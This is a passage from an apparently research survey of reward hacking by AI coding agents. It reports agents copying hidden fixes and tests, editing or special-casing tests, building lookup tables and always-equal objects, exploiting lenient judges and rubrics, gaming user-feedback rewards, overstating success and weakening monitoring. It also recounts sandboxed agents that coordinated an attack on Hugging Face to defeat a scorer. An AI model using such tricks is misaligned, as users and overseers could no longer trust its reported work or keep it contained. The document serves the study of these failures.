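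Nearly every model tried to find an existing fix or the hidden tests. Some looked for later versions of the code in the history, some searched Git's internal storage for deleted commits, and some searched the rest of the disk for another copy of the project or the tests. They usually tried to solve the problem first and began searching when they got stuck. More models tended to search on harder tasks. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a description.

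Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. In 60 rollouts, its only flagged behaviour was looking up installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers a normal part of that job. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that earlier users reported, but Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 contradicts this. The results probably differ because Cursor's agents could edit files and use the web, where most of the copying took place. Instructions also have an effect, since Jain found that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

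Gui argues that models learn this habit from training in environments that leak the answer, but the experiment cannot confirm that because it tested only finished models. *SWE-Master* (2026) offers some support. Its developers blocked the model's attempts to retrieve fixes throughout training. When they later removed the block, the model scored slightly lower, which they suggest is because it had never learned to use such shortcuts well.

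### When looking up a fix is ordinary practice

Programmers constantly read a project's history to find out why a line is there and search for other reports of an error they encounter. If someone has already fixed the bug in a newer version, copying that fix into the older version is usually better than writing a new one. A user who asks an agent to repair a program would normally want it to do the same.

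Whether copying a fix is reward hacking therefore depends on the true objective. If the objective is a working program, a copied fix achieves it. In training, the objective is a policy that can fix new bugs, and copying earns the reward without teaching that skill. Similarly, if a benchmark is supposed to measure skill, copying raises the score without demonstrating it. Jain points out that some evaluations are meant to test how well agents use everything around a project, and open access may be appropriate in those.

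One reasonable way to decide what information a training task should allow is to ask whether it would exist if the bug were new. Documentation, earlier commits and reports of similar bugs would exist, but the hidden tests and a later commit containing the fix would not. Weakening a test so that a broken program passes is cheating in any setting, because the bug remains.

Fixes that the model remembers from its training are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about them. Gui counts them as honest work, because the model started with that knowledge. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count them as exploits if the agent bases its code on the remembered fix. No restriction on the environment can prevent a model from using what it remembers.

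Ludwig and colleagues also tested whether agents look up fixes because nobody has told them not to. Under ordinary instructions, which did not mention looking up fixes, three models tried to take a shortcut in 61 to 90 percent of rollouts on SWE-bench Multilingual. Blocking network access hardly changed how often they tried. But when the instructions told them to write their own solution and listed the forbidden sources, the rate fell to between 9 and 14 percent. The pass rate of the model that had relied most on shortcuts fell from 89.6 to 76.9 percent.

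The same three models also judged which attempts used shortcuts, although people who checked some of the rollouts agreed with them on 88 percent of attempts. The drop is much larger than the one BAITBENCH's validity rule produced, perhaps because a forbidden source is easier to recognise than an invalid method. The drop suggests that much of the copying under ordinary instructions happened because agents treated it as allowed.

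A monitor that penalises lookups in every training task could teach the policy to avoid searching for an existing fix even when a user would want one. The Qwen team's three benchmarks could not reveal this, because their clean rate counts a successful search as a failure.

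## Web pages and large programs graded by judges and users

A test can check that a booking form stores the right date, but not whether the form looks good, whether a first-time visitor can use it, or whether another programmer could maintain its code. Users also want things they never mention. Someone who asks for a booking page rarely adds that the text must be readable on a phone, and may think of it only when the text isn't. To reward these qualities, developers need a verifier that can judge them, such as a language model, an expert or the user.

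### Three demands on a verifier

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that a verifier should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is practical to run on every training attempt. A faithful one measures what the user wants, not just a narrow part of it. A robust one stays accurate on unusual inputs and against a policy trained to score well on it. The team claims that most verifiers meet only two of these demands. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

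Suppose one attempt at the booking page works but has pale grey text on a white background. It would pass the tests, but a judge with a screenshot could mark it down. Another attempt has clear text but a button that does nothing, and a judge might pass it because the button's code looks right. An expert would catch either fault in perhaps five minutes. But a training step with 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks produces 1,024 pages, which would take the expert about 85 hours to check.

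The claim fits this example, but the categories are less clear-cut in practice. The team's own coding policy often used suspected shortcuts to pass tests, so tests are robust only when the environment hides the answer. People can be fooled too, as happened with the simulated claw. According to *CogEvol* (2026), a general-purpose web agent that can operate a page sensibly is too slow to provide a training reward, because it needs between five minutes and tens of minutes per page.

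### Judging pages from code and screenshots

The Qwen team's first judge for web pages was static. It received screenshots, the source code and a checklist, and scored each checklist item from 0 to 10. The checklists for 671 tasks averaged 25.9 items. About 38 percent of the items covered function, about 19 percent covered content, and the rest covered appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

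The team ranked eight models by the judge's scores and compared the result with a human ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.71 or 0.79, depending on which model served as the judge, which means the judge put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, the judge agreed with people only 34 to 41 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree half the time if there were no ties, so ties probably explain part of the low figure.

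The individual comparisons are more relevant to training than the model rankings. A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, which cancels many of the judge's errors, while a policy update compares a few attempts at the same task. The judge that ranked the models better did worse on individual comparisons.

During training on static judges, the policies wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript (the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour), and this raised their scores. One possible reason is that the checklist judge, according to its instructions, can verify dynamic behaviour only from the code. Code for an animation can then earn credit even if the animation never runs.

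### Puzzles with misleading descriptions

A judge that reads an author's work may also read the author's claims about it. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of this in ACES, a system that generates Python puzzles. ACES prompts a language model to write a puzzle that requires a particular combination of skills, such as recursion and hashing. Another model then labels the skills that the finished puzzle requires. ACES stores the puzzle under those labels and uses stored puzzles as examples in later prompts.

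In early experiments, the generator sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle with a description that listed all the requested skills. The labelling model relied on the description, so the system filed the puzzle under a rare combination of skills. ACES often picked examples from rare combinations, so the misleading descriptions spread to new puzzles even though nobody had trained the generator. Dharna and colleagues report that most of the archive's categories filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated puzzles.

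The fix was to hide the generator's description from the labelling model. In the published system, a separate request produces a new description from the finished puzzle and its solution, without mentioning the skills the generator was asked for. Dharna and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the labelling model receives only the code.

The measure of difficulty was harder to game because it came from running code. A solver model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the fewer attempts succeed, the harder the puzzle is rated, as long as at least one succeeds. Pourcel and colleagues point out that a puzzle could still get a high difficulty score by randomly accepting any answer one time in 50, though they never saw this happen.

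### Judges that operate the page

The Qwen team responded to the ever-longer code with a grading system that uses the page. A planning model reads the checklist and a summary of the page's controls, then writes a complete list of actions, such as opening a menu and filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, and a judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes much less computation than running an agent that decides after each click, but the plan cannot adapt if the page does something unexpected.

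Policies trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks than those trained with static judges, and their code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to a reward based on what the page does. But the judge model also receives the source code, so longer code might still influence it.

The team also had a model write four pages for each request and trained it on the page that the interactive judge scored highest. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because the interactive judge also scores that benchmark, and repeated scoring of the same model varied by up to 30 points.

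A policy can also exploit a judge that operates the page. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model mainly on requests for browser games. Their judge played each game for up to eight turns and scored it from 0 to 100. A separate benchmark then rated the trained model's games.

| Reward | Function | Appearance | Overall |
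|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.1 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| Score from the judge that plays | 60.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| The same score, with a penalty for poor appearance | 58.2 | 82.3 | 70.3 |

When the judge's score was the only reward, the policy simplified the graphics and left out features, while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. The games worked better but looked worse. Scores on a benchmark of ordinary web pages rose from 48.8 to 52.2, so that benchmark did not reveal the problem.

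The researchers then compared a screenshot of each game with a screenshot of a reference game written by GPT-5.5. They subtracted up to 100 points if the new game looked clearly worse, and nothing if it looked as good or better. This penalty restored the games' appearance but lost about half of the gain in function. Using the model's own earlier games as references worked nearly as well at first, but several scores fell later in training.

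### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

If a policy learns to satisfy a rubric without improving its answers, either the judge is applying the rubric wrongly or the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these causes for medical and science questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. For each answer, a training judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was

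(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel and the training judge used the same rubrics, so any difference in their scores came from how they applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

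| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the criteria that the weaker judge newly credited were unmet according to the whole panel. The policy trained with that judge eventually gave worse answers. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

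The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36 percent of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by listing two items where the criterion required three. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer did not state, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29 percent it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

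A panel of leading models is expensive to consult throughout training, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and calculated

average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question and rubric)],

where *p* is the probability that the policy gives to each token. The result is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it does not identify the criteria that the judge gets wrong.

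The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained on medical prompts with that judge, the three models on the panel compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original's on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

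The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria that rewarded content and slightly fewer of those that penalised faults. The number of false claims also rose, though mainly because longer answers contained more claims of every kind.

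The comparison without rubrics may exaggerate the decline, because its instructions told the judges to rate conciseness and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Other instructions might have favoured the longer answers more. The study also never trained a policy on a better-balanced rubric, so it does not show how much of the gap such a rubric would close. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that a policy cannot rely on a fixed template, but this would not help with a fault that no criterion covers.

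Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted one bias at a time, adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, particular words, blessing phrases or a fixed format. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset.

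On instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The policy found a feature sooner if, early in training, that feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Rewarding good answers also made the feature more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. In the two combinations without hacking, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

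The planted biases also reduced the model's ability. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Users as verifiers

Users know what they wanted, including things they did not say, and many comment on an agent's work without being asked. The Qwen team collected 125,528 rollouts in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 3.5 percent of replies were positive, 20.0 percent negative and 76.6 percent neutral. Satisfied users usually move on to the next request without comment.

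The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because a policy could learn to exploit it. Instead, it trained directly on the recorded responses. For each response that a user had approved or rejected, let

*r* = Σ log(*p*new/*p*old),

summed over the tokens in the response, where *p*old is a token's probability before training and *p*new its current probability. Training raises σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for approved responses and σ(−β(*r* − *z*)) for rejected ones. Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the feedback counts, and *z* is a running average of *r*. The policy thus becomes more likely to produce approved responses and less likely to produce rejected ones. It learns to imitate the neutral ones as usual.

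Compared with imitating every response equally, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2 to 59.8 percent, and on an internal programming benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. Discarding the rejected responses lowered the average over three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, perhaps because a response that a user rejects for one mistake can still contain a lot of competent work.

These labels are biased because they come from professional engineers at one company and because users complain only about faults they notice. A neutral reply may therefore follow a response with a hidden security hole. The team points out that 60.8 percent of replies were negative in failed rollouts and only 7.6 percent in successful ones, but the same model labelled both the replies and the outcomes. Most of the benchmarks rely on tests, so they do not measure whether the policy became better at meeting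 users' unstated wishes.

The Qwen team considers users relatively robust verifiers because users judge whether the work is useful to them. Cursor has tested this more directly by training its Composer model on users' reactions to the live product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the company can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code.

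Composer also learned two hacks during training. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

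In both cases, the faults were in the rules that turned users' reactions into rewards. No user had mistaken bad work for good. Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are harder to get away with in a live product, because users with work to do will complain. That is plausible for an assistant that asks too many questions, but users are less likely to complain about damage they cannot see.

### An agent that inspects whole programs

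When an agent writes a complete program from a description, a user may need days to discover its faults, and tests written in advance cannot cover every design. The Qwen team therefore built an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist, examines and runs the program, and gives it an overall score. The team measured the evaluator's accuracy on 104 tasks based on existing projects, with up to four generated programs per task, using the projects' original tests as an approximate standard.

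Early versions of the evaluator were too lenient. They often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions in a program that could not start. They sometimes fixed bugs before grading, ran the tests that came with the program instead of writing their own, or excused failures. The team added instructions against each behavior. At first, the program the evaluator scored highest was also the best by the original tests in 57.9 percent of tasks. After three more revisions, this rose to 67.4 percent. A further revision with longer lists of rules lowered it to 59.6 percent, apparently because the model could not follow so many instructions at once.

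Claude Opus 4.7, the best of four models tried as the evaluator, picked the best program 70.4 percent of the time. A score of 8 or above was supposed to indicate a pass, but the programs it scored that high passed only 61.5 percent of their original tests on average. Some of those tests may require details that the description left out, so some failures may not be the evaluator's mistake.

The team then used an evaluator to select training examples for a smaller model, whose benchmark score was 11.41 before training. One model had both written and graded the example programs, so the grades may have been biased towards its own habits. Training on 9,139 examples that scored at least 8 raised the smaller model's score to 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number chosen at random. The difference is small, since scores in another run moved by two or three points between checkpoints. Training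 on all 19,050 examples, without filtering by the evaluator, gave 24.75. Because the evaluator only selected finished examples, the experiment does not show how accurate its scores would remain if a policy were trained to raise them.

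## How often current agents cheat, and whether stronger ones do it more

Published rates of reward hacking for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5, include 0.7, 2.3, 44, 76 and 92 percent. Most of this spread comes from the design of the tests. Some tasks contain a shortcut, some have no honest solution, and researchers disagree about which behaviour to count as reward hacking.

### Four benchmarks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, most of the test cases and the script that ran them, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the script. Nearly all the problems were solvable, but nine were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some correct answers or contained a mistake. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, cheated on one of the 145 ordinary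 problems (0.7 percent) and four of the nine ambiguous ones (44 percent).

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents coding tasks that they can't pass honestly. It takes 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written description, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3. Agents are told to follow the description and to stop if they find a flawed test, so any pass counts as cheating. With one expected value altered, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the bug fixes but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems.

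*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching server logs or speeding up a program. Each job can be done honestly, but the agent could also take shortcuts. In one task, an agent has to search a large log for certain records, and a nearby folder of files meant for the grader contains the answers. Thaman argues that this isn't a trap, because other benchmarks also leave test files where agents can read them. The benchmark applies fixed rules to the log of each run to decide what counts as a hack.

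The main experiment in *SpecBench* had agents write 30 programs, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while held-out tests combined those features as real use would. The hacking score is the pass rate on the visible tests minus that on the held-out tests.

| Benchmark | Honest solution? | What counts as a hack | Results | Trend with capability |
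|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark | Yes | Logged actions that break a rule, such as reading the grader's files | 0 to 13.9% of runs, across 13 models | Weak |
| Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench | No | Any pass | GPT-5: 76% on bug fixes, 2.9% on contest problems | Stronger models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than an older one |
| Gabor and colleagues' EvilGenie | Yes, except on some ambiguous problems | Copied answers or altered tests, confirmed by a person | 0.7 to 2.1% on ordinary problems, 22 to 44% on ambiguous ones, for three commercial agents | Falls among Claude reasoning models, with no clear trend over time across developers |
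| *SpecBench* | Yes | Visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate | Gap of 43 to 48 points for Claude Code | Stronger models have smaller gaps |

Of the four, EvilGenie tested the newest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their developers have since released stronger ones.

### What moves the rate

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. On contest problems whose tests contradicted each other, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under their loosest prompt and 1 percent under their strictest. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which no program could do without cheating, while the strictest told it to stop and explain the problem. Under the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated a third of the time. The wording mattered less on bug fixes, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate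 only from 54 to 66 percent.

Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person helped more there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating therefore seems to happen because agents have no other way to finish.

How often agents cheat also depends on the environment. Thaman ran the same tasks with the grader's files out of reach, stricter checks on each step and file names that varied between runs. The average rate of hacking fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. In BAITBENCH, where every task has a known shortcut, the average rate of hacking was 57 percent.

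The measured rate of cheating also depends on what counts as cheating. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, copied test answers on 2.1 percent of EvilGenie's ordinary problems. On another 20.7 percent it submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small cases properly but returns the same fixed answer for all large ones. They class this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. A programming contestant who had run out of ideas might submit the same program as a best effort, but counting such solutions would raise the rate more than tenfold.

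Gabor and colleagues also question whether some of the behavior reported as cheating in ImpossibleBench should count as cheating. Many of the agents reported had corrected a test that was wrong. The instructions forbade this, but a programmer might welcome it.

How evaluators score cheating can also change how capable a model appears. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR scored cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it scored cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

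### How well tests and judges catch hacks

EvilGenie directly compares two common ways of detecting hacks. For one of them, hidden tests, Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Their tables for the three commercial agents add up to 14 hacks in 462 submissions. The hidden tests flagged seven of these hacks, along with three heuristic solutions and four honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Four other hacks passed the hidden tests too. The remaining three failed even the visible tests, so checking only successful programs would have missed them.

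GPT-5 did better as a judge. Given the problem and the final program for each of 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, it missed two known hacks and wrongly flagged three submissions. Four of those five errors were on ambiguous problems, where people could also disagree. But people reviewed only the submissions that at least one detector had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a hack that every detector missed could have gone uncounted.

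ImpossibleBench does not have this weakness, because every pass is known to be a hack. Zhong and colleagues found that judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the hacks on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on bug fixes, which involve many files. Some of the missed hacks came with a plausible excuse. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace some outdated settings. It instead gave the outdated setting priority, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility. Hacking rates that depend on a judge are therefore more likely to be too low for large projects than for short programs.

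### Whether stronger agents hack more

The early evidence comes from small policies in simulators. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept each flawed proxy reward fixed and varied the agent's capability, for example by enlarging its network or training it longer. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some environments, the true reward dropped suddenly when agents became able to carry out a different strategy.

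A later case from NetHack suggests how this can happen. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, and the task counted as complete if the Oracle appeared next to the agent on the screen. Klissarov and colleagues' *Motif* (2023) added a reward for events that a language model rated as promising, and the resulting agent survived long enough to find a hack. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then stood beside other monsters until one looked like the Oracle. The same loophole was open to agents with earlier exploration methods, but they almost never got far enough to use it.

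Two METR reports from 2026 contain similar evidence. In one, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The other, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero quotes its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor's sealed rerun also affected Opus 4.8 far more than the older Opus 4.6.

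However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not hack at all on the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark. Opus 4.5 also had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 88.5 percent. The next most successful model, o3, hacked in 11.8 percent of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and hacking was only about 0.26.

*SpecBench* reports the opposite trend. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but those with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, failed more of the held-out ones.

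This pattern is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest but less able programmer would produce it too. In SpecBench's database task, a typical agent wrote separate code for each kind of query without connecting the parts. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The paper describes this as unintentional and deliberate exploits as rare. On some tasks the gap hardly changed even when the agents could see tests much like the held-out ones, so they probably lacked the ability to pass them. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, for another purpose, also had a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, which its developers' tests had never covered.

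In one deliberate exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but replaced it with the table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

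SpecBench reports in its abstract that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile of runs, not the average. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

### Why the trends disagree

A stronger agent is better at finding hacks, but it is also better at solving the task honestly, so it needs them less. Which effect is larger should depend on how hard the honest solution is.

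Thaman tested part of this by making the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 actions, up from 12. Hacking increased in all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3, from zero to 1.8 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and from zero to 1.2 percent for Opus 4.5. Chance could explain either of the last two increases alone, but not an increase in all 13 models. Hacking also rose sharply when a job was long enough to include a step that the agent could not check itself.

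On a fixed set of solvable tasks, a newer model may hack less because it can solve more of them honestly. Gabor and colleagues give the same warning about EvilGenie, where newer Claude models hack less but may still hack on harder problems. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution, so greater skill cannot reduce the need to cheat, and stronger models generally cheated more on them.

This also explains why Zhong and colleagues, who expected more cheating on harder tasks, found more on the impossible versions of easy ones. No agent could solve any of the impossible versions honestly, so a harder original task only made the code harder to understand, and an agent has to understand some of the code even to cheat.

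Capability does not fully explain how often models cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less on ImpossibleBench than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. No model can pass the benchmark's tasks honestly, so some difference in training must have reduced the newer models' tendency to cheat.

Rates near zero also call for caution, and differences among them mean little. Thaman's samples are small enough that the true rate for the two Claude models could be as high as 1.3 percent. Some of the other low figures are hard to interpret, because the paper describes fewer than 100 scored attempts per model on each kind of task but reports a rate of 0.4 percent for one such set, which is less than one attempt.

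METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR would want to know whether it had stopped cheating or learned to hide it. METR thinks a test before release cannot settle this, because the answer requires access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

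### More elaborate hacks

Rogero separates how often models hack from how sophisticated the hacks are. The evidence on frequency is mixed, but most of the evidence on sophistication suggests that it is increasing. For example, the boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon by trial and error, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

Models that cheat at similar rates can do so in very different ways. On ImpossibleBench's contradictory bug fixes, GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 percent. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as code that detected a particular test or counted how many times the test had called it. In one case, the test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 created an object that would compare as equal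 to any text.

Preventing cheating requires different measures depending on how the agent cheats. Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them, and Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective against Opus 4.1. But it doesn't stop an agent from passing the tests by returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything it is compared with.

Agents sometimes reveal their more elaborate hacks in their written reasoning. Among models whose reasoning was available, 72 percent of the hacks in Thaman's benchmark came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. For instance, the agent that found the grader's files might reason that an index would save it from reading the whole log. A monitor that relied on such justifications would miss the other 28 percent.

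### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

Thaman compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 hacked the reward in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, and the gap was between 12 and 15 percentage points on every kind of task.

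*SpecBench* cites this comparison as a finding that reinforcement learning raises the rate of hacking from V3's to R1-Zero's, but the comparison does not establish that, and Thaman does not claim it does. Besides the difference in reinforcement learning, V3 learned from examples that R1-Zero never saw, and learning from examples may discourage hacks.

Thaman finds that at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models that depend most on reinforcement learning hack more often. At OpenAI, the rate rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3. The Anthropic evidence is less convincing because it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Sonnet 4.5, and both can reason at length before answering. Thaman says the models with low rates were also trained with reinforcement learning, as part of a broader process, so the method does not necessarily produce a model that hacks often.

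Reward hacking can be hard to produce even on purpose. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, describes an attempt to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack, using about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of faulty verifier. The researchers tried many variations of the method, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the faulty verifier had missed.

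The team then switched to training the models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent, so GPT-OSS was more inclined to hack despite having about the same ability.

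That difference probably matters for reinforcement learning, because a model that rarely attempts a hack will rarely earn a reward for one. EleutherAI suggests this as a reason for Qwen's slow progress. However, the reinforcement learning used smaller Qwen models than the one in this comparison, and the team had not yet completed the same experiment with GPT-OSS.

Rogero cites evidence on both sides. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 learned that its grader rewarded different things from what its users wanted. It strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as training progressed. But a similar failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a model trained on labelled chest scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar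 hospitals.

### Outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks provide little evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where nobody has altered the tests. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examined real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring or review. According to Rogero, both were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a case that was flagrant or had serious consequences. These agents were not earning a training reward at the time, but an agent that claims to have finished a job can win a user's approval much as it would pass a weak test.

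The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them did so, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. The agents kept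 working to secure the score long after they had the answers, which fits Gwern's view that some trained systems pursue reward itself. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that OpenAI said agents had used similar message boards during training since May, so the behaviour may partly have been a habit that training had already rewarded.

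## Penalising, filtering or permitting reward hacks in training

Developers rarely find every loophole before training begins, so they may instead change what happens when the policy exploits an imperfect verifier. They can penalise suspected hacks, leave them out of the update, or openly permit them in the prompt. A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start behaving badly elsewhere, and permission is mainly meant to limit this wider misbehaviour rather than the cheating itself.

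### What else a model learns

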